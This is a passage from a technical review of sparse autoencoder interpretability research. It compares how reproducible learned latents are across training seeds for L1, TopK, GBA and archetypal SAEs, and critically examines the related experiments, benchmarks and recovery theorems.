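| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The L1 SAEs had about 50 unstable latents each and the TopK SAEs about 1,600. The L1 SAEs also explained the least variance, but the other runs suggest that this isn't the only reason they were more stable. An L1 SAE that explained 0.856 of the variance had 0.6% unstable latents, while a TopK SAE that explained 0.862 had 5.3%. The L1 SAE needed almost three times as many active latents for this, 91 compared with 32.

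TopK and BatchTopK gave nearly identical results, so it makes little difference whether the limit on active latents applies to each input or to the whole batch. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the hard limit itself causes most of the instability. Among TopK SAEs, raising $K$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%, which agrees with the effect Paulo and Belrose found.

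The percentages depend on the setting. In a second comparison at the same layer and width, 8.0% of TopK latents were unstable and 44.7% were stable. On GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. On Gemma 2 2B, it was below 5% at all three layers tested.

The effect of width was less regular than Paulo and Belrose had found. Quadrupling the number of latents reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but increased it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. At layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, both the unstable and the stable share fell, leaving a larger share in between. Whether wider SAEs are less reproducible therefore depends on the model and on whether one measures the stable or the unstable share.

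Longer training doesn't remove the unstable group. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. It was already 9.8% after one billion tokens, so the next nine billion removed less than a fifth of the unstable latents. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly.

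### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents activate less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tend to respond more to the spelling of words than to their meaning. Typical descriptions of unstable latents mention "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word, while those of stable latents mention the phrase "no longer" or words for storage containers. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, without being told what the labels meant, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

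Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much each group contributes by setting some of its latents to zero. They zeroed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are less active. Zeroing the unstable latents still did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations.

These averages make seed dependence less worrying for anyone mainly interested in reconstruction. Seed dependence matters more to someone looking for a particular rare concept, because a latent active on one token in a million could be important on that token and still have almost no effect on an average over all tokens.

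The agreement between runs might also come from SAE training rather than from the language model. To check this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and unstable latents became the majority over a wide range of similarity thresholds. The two sets of SAEs had the same architecture and training settings, so the stable latents found in the trained GPT-2 probably reflect something it learned.

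Many latents in SAEs trained on the random network also had descriptions with high scores, even though they didn't reappear in other runs. So a good description, like that of the Supreme Court latent, isn't enough to establish that an unmatched latent represents a feature the language model learned.

### The same subspace, divided differently

Unstable latents tend to lie in a subspace that changes little from run to run. To estimate its size, Gerasimov and colleagues used effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions is spread over. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the effective rank was about 450–500 for unstable latents and about 620 for an equally large sample of stable ones.

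They then found the main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE. These directions accounted for almost as much of the unstable latents in a second SAE as in the first. A linear classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions also worked almost as well on another.

This is decent evidence that the unstable latents aren't located at random, but the shared subspace is large. A random direction in 768 dimensions has, on average, 59% of its squared length inside any given 450-dimensional subspace. So the finding narrows down where the unstable latents lie but gives little information about what they represent.

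Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions to test whether a shared subspace could produce unstable latents. Eighty features had random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features, so about half the activations contained two or more features from the plane.

Such sums are ambiguous because one latent halfway between two features can replace both, as with code and Python. With 20 features there are many such alternatives, and the seed can affect which of them a TopK SAE learns. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly, while the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

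However, ambiguity within the plane can't fully explain that 25%. Twenty directions around a plane are on average 18 degrees apart, while the paper's usual similarity threshold of 0.7 allows a difference of 46 degrees. If every run had placed 20 latents in the plane, nearly all of them would have had a match. At that threshold, many of the corresponding latents must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane or gone unused.

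The activations also contained more information about the planar features than the SAEs had extracted. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs with exactly one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of the other latents, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The centres of these clusters matched the true features considerably better than the unstable latents did. The method isn't practical, because it requires knowing the number of planar features. But the result suggests that seed dependence arises partly because training fails to find the features, and not only because the data don't determine them.

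Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that shared subspaces are one mechanism behind seed dependence. They acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

### A study with the opposite ranking

Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs learned the most consistent features across random seeds and L1 SAEs the least consistent. They measured consistency with the PW-MCC, the average absolute similarity between latents matched one-to-one across seeds. They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens, using three seeds at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, and two seeds at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents.

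| Method | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| P-annealing | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 |

TopK ranked first and L1 last on both Pythia and Gemma. JumpReLU ranked second-to-last on Pythia but second on Gemma, so the methods alone don't determine the full ranking.

The results also depended on how often a latent was active. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, latents active on at most 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners. The average rose steadily with frequency and reached 0.96 for the most active latents. Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern among the least and most active latents, but many of their unmatched latents were active more often than latents that all nine SAEs shared.

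### Why the results conflict

The studies largely agree about TopK SAEs. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia, 83% of the latents had a partner with a similarity above 0.58. Combined with the overall average of 0.82, this implies that between roughly half and 83% had a partner at 0.7 or higher. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, about 75% did, which is within that range.

The two studies do conflict on L1 SAEs, and their different measures can't explain it. In the L1 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the latents had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. The average similarity would be about 0.54 even if those matches were all exactly 0.7 and all other matches were zero. The L1 SAEs of Song and colleagues averaged 0.47 on Pythia. One-to-one matching would barely lower the 0.54, because Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches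 with it in their main TopK comparison. The L1 SAEs themselves must therefore differ.

The choice of Pythia-160M cannot explain the difference between L1 and TopK either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares L1 and BatchTopK on the same model, with five seeds, an L0 of about 60 and 1,500 selected latents per SAE. On one measure of sharing between seeds, L1 scored 97% and BatchTopK 15%. On another, L1 scored 77% and BatchTopK 45%. L1 scored higher on both measures in all six models for which the paper reports both methods.

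These experiments also suggest that BatchTopK SAEs are unstable partly because of the "massive activations" of the title, a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. Training the SAEs with a bypass for these values raised one of BatchTopK's two scores on Pythia-160M from 15% to 83%. The other score rose only from 45% to 46%, so it's unclear how much of the dictionary benefits.

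Tuning probably affected the size of the gap between TopK and L1, but it is unlikely to have reversed the ranking. Song and colleagues chose the sparsity setting that gave each method its highest PW-MCC and didn't match the methods on L0. On Pythia, the chosen setting for TopK was $K = 20$. A small $K$ tends to make dictionaries more consistent, but they tuned the L1 penalty for consistency too. Even at $K = 32$, the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had a much larger unstable share than L1 SAEs with 62 active latents. On Pythia, the best settings for both TopK and L1 were at the edge of the range that Song and colleagues tried, so either method might have done better outside it.

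Dead latents are the most plausible explanation for the L1 SAEs' lower PW-MCC. A dead latent never learns a useful direction, but it counts as much as any other latent in the average. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAEs had more dead or very rare latents than their TopK SAEs, and that the most common similarity between matched L1 latents was near zero. If live latents matched at about 0.8, as in the TopK SAEs, and dead ones scored zero, the average would fall to 0.47 if about 40% of latents were dead.

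Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Only 0.3% of their L1 latents counted as unstable, and a latent that stayed at its random initial direction would almost certainly have been among them. So if the count included all latents, very few were dead. The comparison on six models selected 1,500 latents per SAE, which would presumably also exclude dead ones. But this explanation is a conjecture, because Song and colleagues don't report how many L1 latents were dead or how well the live ones matched. Recalculating the PW-MCC for live latents alone would test it directly.

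Data order is a less likely cause. Paulo and Belrose kept it the same across seeds, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues describe their runs as differing only in initialization seed, which suggests that they did too. If the order did vary, it would have had to harm L1 much more than TopK, and there is no evidence for that. Training length could also matter, since Song and colleagues trained on half as many tokens as Gerasimov and colleagues, but the shorter training would also have had to affect L1 much more than TopK.

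How stable a method such as TopK is across seeds can also depend heavily on other training details. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with the default settings of a common benchmark. Across three seeds, the SAEs shared fewer than 2% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found 42% with essentially the same definition of a shared latent, but they used a different model and trained on a different part of it.

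On balance, the evidence suggests that live latents are more stable across seeds in L1 SAEs than in TopK SAEs. Three studies found this, and the exception has a plausible explanation. However, Song and colleagues show that a TopK SAE can be fairly consistent when its settings are chosen for that purpose.

### One decomposition among many, or an attainable standard

Paulo and Belrose think SAE features are best viewed as a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not as a list of the features the model really uses. On this view, a different seed gives a different but equally legitimate division. *PhysSAE* (2026) takes a similar position on networks trained to solve physics equations. Its SAEs had an average similarity of only about 0.35 between seeds, which it attributes to "different but equally valid decompositions".

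However, low similarity could also mean that none of the SAEs learned the features well, as probably happened in some of the tests on synthetic data, so it doesn't establish that the decompositions are equally valid. The sharp drop in stability on the random network is also evidence that the choice of features isn't entirely arbitrary. If it were, half of the TopK latents on the trained GPT-2 would be unlikely to reappear in at least 95% of runs.

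Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency as a requirement and measure it routinely. If a new run produces different latents, someone has to redo the interpretation. When an SAE's training data are private, outsiders can't check the data, but they can place more trust in a latent that appears in every run. Methods that remove or strengthen a concept in a model also rely on the latent they act on being well defined.

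A PW-MCC of about 0.8 supports the claim that fairly high consistency is attainable, and Chen and colleagues also report that seeds agree better when training controls how often each latent activates. Song and colleagues concede that perfect agreement on every feature is hard to achieve with real data. Agreement is hardest to achieve for rare features, and an average of 0.8 can hide poor results for them, so Song and colleagues recommend reporting consistency together with how often the latents activate.

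The two positions are partly compatible, since the stable latents come near the standard that Song and colleagues propose and the unstable ones fit Paulo and Belrose's description fairly well. They disagree in practice about how many more latents better training can make stable. The large differences between training methods suggest that the number is considerable.

Consistency alone is a poor target, because SAEs trained with different seeds can learn the same wrong dictionary. For example, absorbed latents reduce the L1 penalty, which could make L1 SAEs trained on a language model more consistent without bringing their latents closer to the model's features. None of the comparisons between seeds can rule this out.

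Similar decoder directions don't guarantee similar effects on the model either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies report both how many matched pairs have high decoder similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the output. In its experiments on DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The test is more relevant than the angle between decoder directions for someone who wants to remove a concept from a model.

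## Training by controlling how often each latent activates

The L1 penalty and TopK both restrict latent activity on each input separately. Chen and colleagues proposed group bias adaptation (GBA) to remedy the faults of both methods. GBA gives each latent a target frequency, the share of inputs on which it should be active, and adjusts the latent's bias to bring its actual frequency closer to that target.

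GBA is based on the idea that a latent for a single feature should be active on exactly the inputs that contain the feature. If the feature is present on 1% of inputs, the latent should be active on 1% too. The L1 penalty affects how often a latent is active only indirectly, through a coefficient $\lambda$ whose effect shifts as the weights change during training. TopK fixes the number of active latents on each input, but a single latent can still be active on nearly all inputs or on none. GBA's loss has no sparsity penalty, so it lacks the term that causes L1 shrinkage.

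### The training loop

The SAE in GBA has tied weights and a trainable output scale $a_m$ for each latent, which multiplies the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Training rescales every input to length one and then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the latents into equal groups and give group $k$ a target frequency $p_k$. The 2025 preprint uses ten groups by default, with targets that fall by a constant factor from 10% to 0.1% (10%, 6%, 3.6% and so on).
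2. Train the weights, output scales and pre-bias on the squared error alone, with a standard optimizer. Leave the biases $b_m$ out of this step.
3. Over a buffer of recent inputs, record the share $\hat p_m$ on which each latent was active and its largest pre-activation $r_m$. If the latent was never active, $r_m$ is zero.
4. Update each bias by the rule

$$b_m \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(b_m - \gamma_- r_m,\ -1) & \text{if } \hat p_m > p_k, \\ \min(b_m + \gamma_+ \bar r_k,\ 0) & \text{if } \hat p_m < \epsilon, \\ b_m & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

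5. Empty the buffer and return to step 2.

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average of $r_m$ over the latents in the group that were active at least once. The rates $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$ are both 0.01, and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. Lowering a latent's bias by $r_m$ would stop it from activating on any input in the buffer, so each update lowers the bias by only a hundredth of $r_m$.

Suppose a group has three latents and a target of 1%, and the buffer holds 40,000 inputs:

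| Latent | Active on | Largest pre-activation | Old bias | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 inputs (3%) | 0.50 | −0.100 | −0.105 |
| 2 | 80 inputs (0.2%) | 0.30 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 3 | none | 0 | −0.300 | −0.296 |

Latent 1 activates too often, so its bias falls by $0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.005$. Latent 3 is inactive and has no positive pre-activation to set the size of the step, so its bias rises by a hundredth of the average for the other two, $0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.004$. Latent 2 activates at only a fifth of its target frequency, but the rule doesn't change its bias.

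### Targets that work as ceilings

As latent 2 shows, the target is an upper limit, and latents can activate much less often than it allows. In a later test on Gemma 2 2B, Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents and a highest target of 50%. If 20 equal groups had targets from 50% down to 0.1% and every latent met its target, about 5,900 latents would be active per input. The trained SAEs had an L0 between 133 and 695. Some of them had more latents in the low-frequency groups, but that alone can't account for such a large difference.

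The limit matters most when a latent's feature is more common than the latent's target. If a latent with a target of 1% represents a feature present on 5% of inputs, its bias keeps falling until only about the strongest fifth of the feature's occurrences activate it. Clamping the bias at −1 can reduce this effect by limiting how far the bias falls, and Chen and colleagues found several latents that were active more often than the highest target. They also introduced the clamp to prevent a feedback loop in which a falling bias made a latent's weights grow, which made the latent more active and lowered the bias further. The upper clamp, at 0, keeps a latent from activating on inputs that don't point in its direction.

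The rule probably makes very rare features hard to represent cleanly. In the preprint's language-model tests, the buffer held 40,000 tokens, so a measured frequency below one in a million means the latent never activated in the buffer. A latent that correctly detects a feature present on one token in a million would not activate in 96% of buffers. Each time, its bias would rise, until the latent began to respond to something else or the bias reached 0.

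GBA also depends on JumpReLU to avoid shrinkage, because lowering the bias of an ordinary ReLU reduces every activation. Chen and colleagues found that GBA with ReLU needed more active latents to make up for the smaller activations, while the choice between ReLU and JumpReLU hardly affected L1 and TopK.

### Neuron resonance

GBA relies on the assumption that a latent's activation frequency influences which feature it learns. To test this, Chen and colleagues generated data in which all features were equally common and trained SAEs in which all latents had the same target frequency. The SAEs recovered the features only when the target was within a certain range around the features' frequency. They call this "neuron resonance", where "neuron" means an SAE latent.

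Roughly, each training step moves a latent towards the inputs that activate it. The inputs that contain its feature all contribute the same direction. Other inputs contribute different directions, which partly cancel, and more so in higher dimensions. If the latent activates far more often than its feature occurs, the unrelated inputs outweigh those that contain the feature.

The convergence proof in the 2025 preprint makes this more precise. Let $\alpha_t$ be the cosine similarity between the latent and its feature after $t$ steps, $p$ the latent's frequency, $f$ the feature's frequency and $d$ the number of dimensions. Ignoring noise and slowly varying factors, the relationship is approximately

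$$\frac{1}{\alpha_t} = 1 + \frac{p}{f d} \cdot \frac{1}{\alpha_{t-1}} .$$

In 100 dimensions, a random latent typically starts with a similarity of about 0.1 to its feature. If the latent is active as often as the feature ($p = f$), the similarity rises to 0.91 after one step and 0.99 after two. If it is active 50 times as often, the similarity never gets above 0.5. At 100 times or more, the latent makes no lasting progress under the formula, so its frequency has to stay well below $d$ times its feature's.

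For data in which each input has the same small number of equally strong features, Chen and colleagues derive the range

$$\frac{1}{n} \ll p \ll \min\left(n^{-(1+h_\star^2)/2},\ \frac{d}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $h_\star$ depends on how the feature strengths are distributed. With three equally strong features per input, $h_\star^2$ is 1/3. For 128 features, the range is therefore 0.8% to 3.9%, provided there are more than five dimensions. The features themselves were each present on $3/128$, or 2.3%, of inputs.

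These limits are only a rough guide, because $\ll$ means "far below" and no frequency can be both far above 0.8% and far below 3.9%. The ICLR version of the paper instead gives the range as $f$ to the smaller of $\sqrt f$ and $df$, up to logarithmic factors, which is 2.3% to 15% for the same data. In the experiment with 128 features, the range of targets that worked was wide, lay above the features' frequency, and included some targets that the preprint's formula excludes.

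With 65,536 features in few dimensions, the successful band was much narrower. The formula predicts this, since the upper limit is then $d/n$. In 16 dimensions, the range would be 0.0015% to 0.024%. Language models probably represent many more features than they have dimensions, so Chen and colleagues expect a narrow band there too. Features in language also differ greatly in frequency, which is why the groups have different targets.

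### Testing the wrong frequencies

A toy experiment in the ICLR version tests activation targets that don't match how often the features occur. It has 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the inputs contain three features and the other half contain 20, so each feature is present on about 9% of inputs. All the SAEs had 8,192 latents.

| Method | Features recovered at similarity 0.9 | At similarity 0.8 |
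|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K = 20$ | 98.4% | 100% |
| TopK, $K = 30$ | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, $K = 50$ | 23.4% | 94.5% |
| GBA, targets 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GBA, targets 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% | 38.3% |

The last two rows are strong evidence that the range of frequencies matters, because they differ only in the highest target. The comparison with TopK is less convincing because the average input has 11.5 features, but Chen and colleagues didn't test any $K$ below 20. They also left out BatchTopK, which would be the natural baseline on this data.

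TopK did as well as GBA on easier data, where every input had exactly three of 4,096 features. Both methods recovered nearly all the features. GBA also settled at about three active latents per input without being given that number, although Chen and colleagues had set its highest target activation frequencies between 0.01% and 0.1%, close to the features' true frequency of 0.07%.

Grouping helps when some features are rarer than others. In a test with 384 features, half of them common and half rare, an SAE with a single frequency target recovered far fewer features once the rare half were less than 0.3 times as common as the rest. An SAE with four groups still found a good portion of the rare features when they were less than 0.1 times as common. But when the two halves differed in strength instead of frequency, grouping had no clear advantage.

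### The recovery theorem

For the simplified version of their method mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues prove that for each feature some latent reaches a cosine similarity that approaches 1 as $n$ grows, within a fixed number of training steps and with high probability. Besides the identifiability conditions, the theorem assumes:

- **Random directions.** The entries of every feature vector are independent draws from a normal distribution.
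- **Balanced features.** All features are about equally common, and each is reasonably strong on a sufficient share of the inputs that contain it.
- **A suitable frequency.** All latents have the same negative bias, which puts their frequency in the range above.
- **Enough latents.** The SAE is wide enough that, for every feature, some latent happens to start out well aligned with it.
- **No interaction.** The output scale is so small that the reconstruction is practically zero, so no latent affects what another one learns.

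The simplified method trains only the weights, with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU or JumpReLU.

The proof also keeps the biases fixed. Because the feature vectors are random, a latent's pre-activations stay approximately normally distributed during the proof's few steps, so a fixed bias is enough to set how often the latent activates. A bias of −2.05 standard deviations makes it active on 2% of inputs. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of frequency, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the update rule in step 4 converges or reaches its targets. Chen and colleagues consider the extension to several groups straightforward, since latents that don't interact can have different biases.

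Another limit is that the theorem guarantees a latent for every feature but allows additional latents that don't match any single feature. In an SAE with many more latents than features, most latents could be mixtures of features and the theorem would still hold. A researcher who doesn't already know the features would have no way to tell which latents match one.

### How many latents the theorem requires

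The width condition is the furthest from practice. Let $h$ be the feature strength that a sufficient share of a feature's occurrences reach, on a scale where the squared strengths on each input add up to 1. Chen and colleagues express the condition approximately as

$$M \ge n \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/h^2} .$$

With 128 features, a frequency of 2% and three equally strong features per input, $h^2$ is 1/3 and the bound is $128 \times 50^3$, or 16 million latents, whereas the corresponding experiment used 512.

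Part of this gap comes from a crude approximation. The theorem states the bound in terms of the bias, as $n \exp(b^2/2h^2)$, and the version with $p$ replaces the exact frequency under a normal distribution with $\exp(-b^2/2)$. At a bias of −2.05, that expression gives 12% instead of 2%. Putting the bias into the theorem's formula gives about 72,000 latents, still 140 times as many as the experiment used. The bound also leaves out factors that matter at small $n$, so neither estimate is exact.

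The width must be large so that, by chance, some latent starts out well aligned with each feature. A feature of strength $h$ activates a latent only if their initial alignment exceeds about $|b|/h$, or roughly 3.6 standard deviations in this example. Few random latents meet this threshold for any given feature, and the number of latents needed grows exponentially with $1/h^2$. Chen and colleagues observed the same exponential pattern in experiments, though at much smaller widths.

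The ICLR version describes the required width as growing linearly with the number of features when $p$ is fixed. But $p$ can't stay fixed, because the permitted range falls as $n$ grows. With three features per input, even the highest permitted frequency makes the approximate bound equal to $n^3$. For 65,536 features that is about 280 trillion latents, whereas the experiment used 262,000. (Anyone who looks up the theorem in the ICLR version should note that its width formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent. The explanation below it has the correct sign.)

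Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the theorem's assumption that latents don't interact. In a real SAE, once one latent reconstructs a feature, the remaining error no longer contains that feature, so training does little to push other latents toward it. In the theorem, any number of latents can learn the same feature, and each feature depends on chance for a latent that learns it. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, GBA's practical success depends on interactions that the proof leaves out. The theorem supports the idea of resonance much more than any prediction about SAEs on language models.

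### Reconstruction on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on the MLP outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, at layers 2, 13 and 26. They used either GitHub code or Wikipedia articles, about 100 million tokens of each, and trained for eight passes over the data. They compared GBA with TopK, L1 and a single-group version of GBA. All four methods used JumpReLU.

At equal sparsity, GBA matched TopK's reconstruction and did better than L1. It also did better than the single-group version at every layer and on both datasets, so using several groups evidently helps beyond just controlling frequency. These results fit the claim that GBA avoids the shrinkage of L1, but better reconstruction doesn't directly measure shrinkage. Gated SAEs also reconstructed better than L1 SAEs, and most of that improvement had causes other than reduced shrinkage.

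### Agreement between seeds

Chen and colleagues tested seed dependence with three runs per method at layer 26, on the GitHub data. They tested only the latents with the strongest or most selective activations, taking the top 0.3% (roughly 200 latents) and the top 0.05% (roughly 33) by each criterion, which makes four comparisons.

GBA was more consistent than TopK in these comparisons, but L1 was more consistent than GBA in three of the four. GBA beat L1 only among the top 0.05% of latents by largest activation. The preprint's summary table gives both L1 and GBA a tick for consistency and TopK a cross. This is a fair summary of the comparisons, but they cover less than 1% of the dictionary.

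The ICLR version adds a test with six seeds that includes all latents. It gives the share of latents that have a match with a similarity above 0.9 in another run, averaged over the 15 pairs of runs. Multiplying the shares by the number of latents compared gives the approximate counts in the last two columns:

| Latents compared | GBA | TopK | GBA count | TopK count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3.66% | 3.17% | 242 | 209 |
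| Top 25% | 1.46% | 1.27% | 241 | 210 |
| Top 50% | 0.73% | 0.63% | 241 | 208 |
| All | 0.37% | 0.32% | 244 | 211 |

The counts hardly change from row to row, so nearly all the matching latents are in the top 10%, and the four rows differ mainly in their denominators. GBA had about 240 reproducible latents out of 66,000, and TopK had about 210.

The difference between GBA and TopK is probably real, since the shares varied little from pair to pair. But by this measure, more than 99% of GBA's latents still have no close match in another run, which readers could easily miss when Chen and colleagues describe GBA's consistency as "significantly higher".

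A similarity of 0.9 is a much stricter requirement than the usual 0.7, so the low shares don't show that these SAEs were worse than those in other studies. Training on only 100 million distinct tokens may also have left many latents poorly trained. The six-seed table omits L1, but the ICLR version again reports that L1 was more consistent than GBA by most criteria. This agrees with larger comparisons by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which L1 SAEs were more reproducible than TopK SAEs.

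### Benchmark results on Gemma 2 2B

For the ICLR version, Chen and colleagues also trained GBA on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B after layer 12 and evaluated it with SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. The table shows five of the measures for SAEs with an L0 of roughly 300 to 470:

| | L1 | TopK | JumpReLU | GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 469 | 334 | 305 | 309 |
| Explained variance | 0.816 | 0.859 | 0.855 | 0.902 |
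| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Live latents | 74% | 87% | 71% | 97% |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.228 | 0.332 | 0.309 | 0.296 |

Among seven methods, GBA scored best on four of nine quality measures and mostly ranked in the middle on the others. It ranked last at classifying texts from a few latents, though all seven methods scored between 0.956 and 0.959 on that task.

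A low absorption score could simply mean that an SAE has no latent for the general feature. To check for this, Chen and colleagues measured how well GBA's latents predicted the first letters of words, which the absorption test uses as its general features. The latents scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. These scores were at least as good as earlier results for standard SAEs.

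GBA may also absorb less. In the earlier example of code and Python, absorption lowers the L1 penalty and frees one of TopK's places. GBA does not penalize a second active latent as long as both stay below their ceilings. If a ceiling is too low, however, the incentive to absorb returns, because a "code" latent that ignores Python is active less often and so stays below its ceiling more easily.

The lead in explained variance deserves more caution. GBA only matched TopK on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but here it left about 30% less variance unexplained. Chen and colleagues trained only the GBA SAEs and took the other scores from the benchmark's published results. They say the other SAEs used the same data and language model, but other differences in training could explain part of the gap.

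### How much tuning remains

The preprint calls GBA "tuning-free" in its summary table and "nearly tuning-free" in the text. The evidence is a set of experiments, all at layer 26 on the GitHub data, that varied the number of groups from 3 to 20, the highest target from 5% to 50% and the lowest from 0.01% to 0.5%. Results changed little with at least ten groups and a highest target of 50%, and they stayed close to TopK's best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Reconstruction was worse when the highest target was 5%, presumably because the SAE couldn't represent common features well.

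This supports setting the highest target to 50%, since a latent with a bias of zero is active on about half of all inputs. Setting the maximum too high seems to do little harm, but setting it too low can ruin the result, as the toy experiment with a maximum of 1% showed. The preprint's default was 10%, and the ICLR version recommends 50%.

The claim holds less well for someone who needs a particular L0. In TopK, $K$ sets L0 directly, whereas Chen and colleagues had to change the lowest target, the group sizes and the rate $\gamma_+$ to vary it on Gemma 2 2B. The lowest L0 they reached was 133, where only 72% of latents were alive and the score for removing spurious correlations fell to 0.107. Pushing further left more than half of the latents dead, which they attribute to the difficulty of keeping very low frequencies stable with limited batch sizes. This restriction may matter in practice,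 since Song and colleagues found that TopK runs on the same layer of this model agreed with each other most at $K = 80$.

As of October 2026, no independent replication of GBA seems to have been published. When Chen and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they changed "Provable Feature Recovery" in the title to "Theory-Grounded Feature Recovery", which better reflects the gap between the theorem and the experiments. The seed comparison is probably the most useful result to repeat. Repeating it with longer training, including L1, and counting matches at a similarity of 0.7 would show whether GBA makes a substantial part of the dictionary reproducible or only a few hundred latents.

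## Other ways to make the learned features more stable

Group bias adaptation changes when latents activate. Other methods restrict the dictionary or combine several training runs, and some have much larger reported gains in agreement between seeds.

### Directions built from the data

In an ordinary SAE, a decoder direction can point anywhere. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of actual activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. These averages form the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every activation. Fel and colleagues expect this to reduce seed dependence because training can no longer settle on directions unrelated to the data.

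A separate weight for each of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and keep only the cluster centres. A relaxed version also lets each direction move a small distance away from its average:

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

The rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, each row of $W$ holds the weights for one direction, and $\Lambda$ contains the small deviations. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $C$ fixed.

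Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries of 2,000 directions on the vision model DINOv2, using the same measure of similarity between runs as the PW-MCC:

| Method | Similarity between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.710 | 0.839 |
| TopK | 0.542 | 0.895 |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 0.899 |
| Relaxed archetypal, with TopK | 0.927 | 0.893 |

The archetypal SAE was far more stable than TopK and explained almost as much variance. L1 was also more stable than TopK but reconstructed less well, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison.

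It is less clear that the convex hull constraint causes the improvement in stability. Fel and colleagues standardise the activations, which normally gives them a mean of zero. The hull then contains the zero vector and extends at least a short way from it in every direction. The learned vectors can therefore still point in any direction, and the constraint only limits their length.

A shared starting point may matter more. The published pseudocode initialises each direction to a specific cluster centre, without randomness. If all runs use the same list of centres, they start from the same dictionary, while ordinary SAEs start from different random ones. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres would show how much of the gain comes from the shared starting point.

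Fel and colleagues also tested whether the directions are meaningful. The last layer of an image classifier has one direction for each class, and they measured how similar the nearest latent's direction was to it. With 32,000 latents, the average similarity on the classifier ConvNeXt was 0.56 for a relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.17 for TopK. With 512 latents, the archetypal version scored 0.12, again compared with 0.17 for TopK. This test may favour directions built from cluster centres, because a classifier's direction for a class often lies near the average activation of that class.

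Another test used collages of four objects, drawn from lists of 9 to 20, and gave the SAE one latent per object. When the best latent for each object was used to detect whether that object was present, average accuracy on DINOv2 was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the length of the list, so the difference is larger than it looks.

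The method needs a clustering step and many more parameters. For 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, $W$ has 512 million weights, about 40 times as many as an ordinary decoder. The method may also be hard to transfer to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text activations.

### Anchoring latents to known directions

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that SAEs fail because the squared error has many equally good solutions. Suppose four features point along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and only one is present at a time. Four latents on the diagonals between them reconstruct every input perfectly, for example

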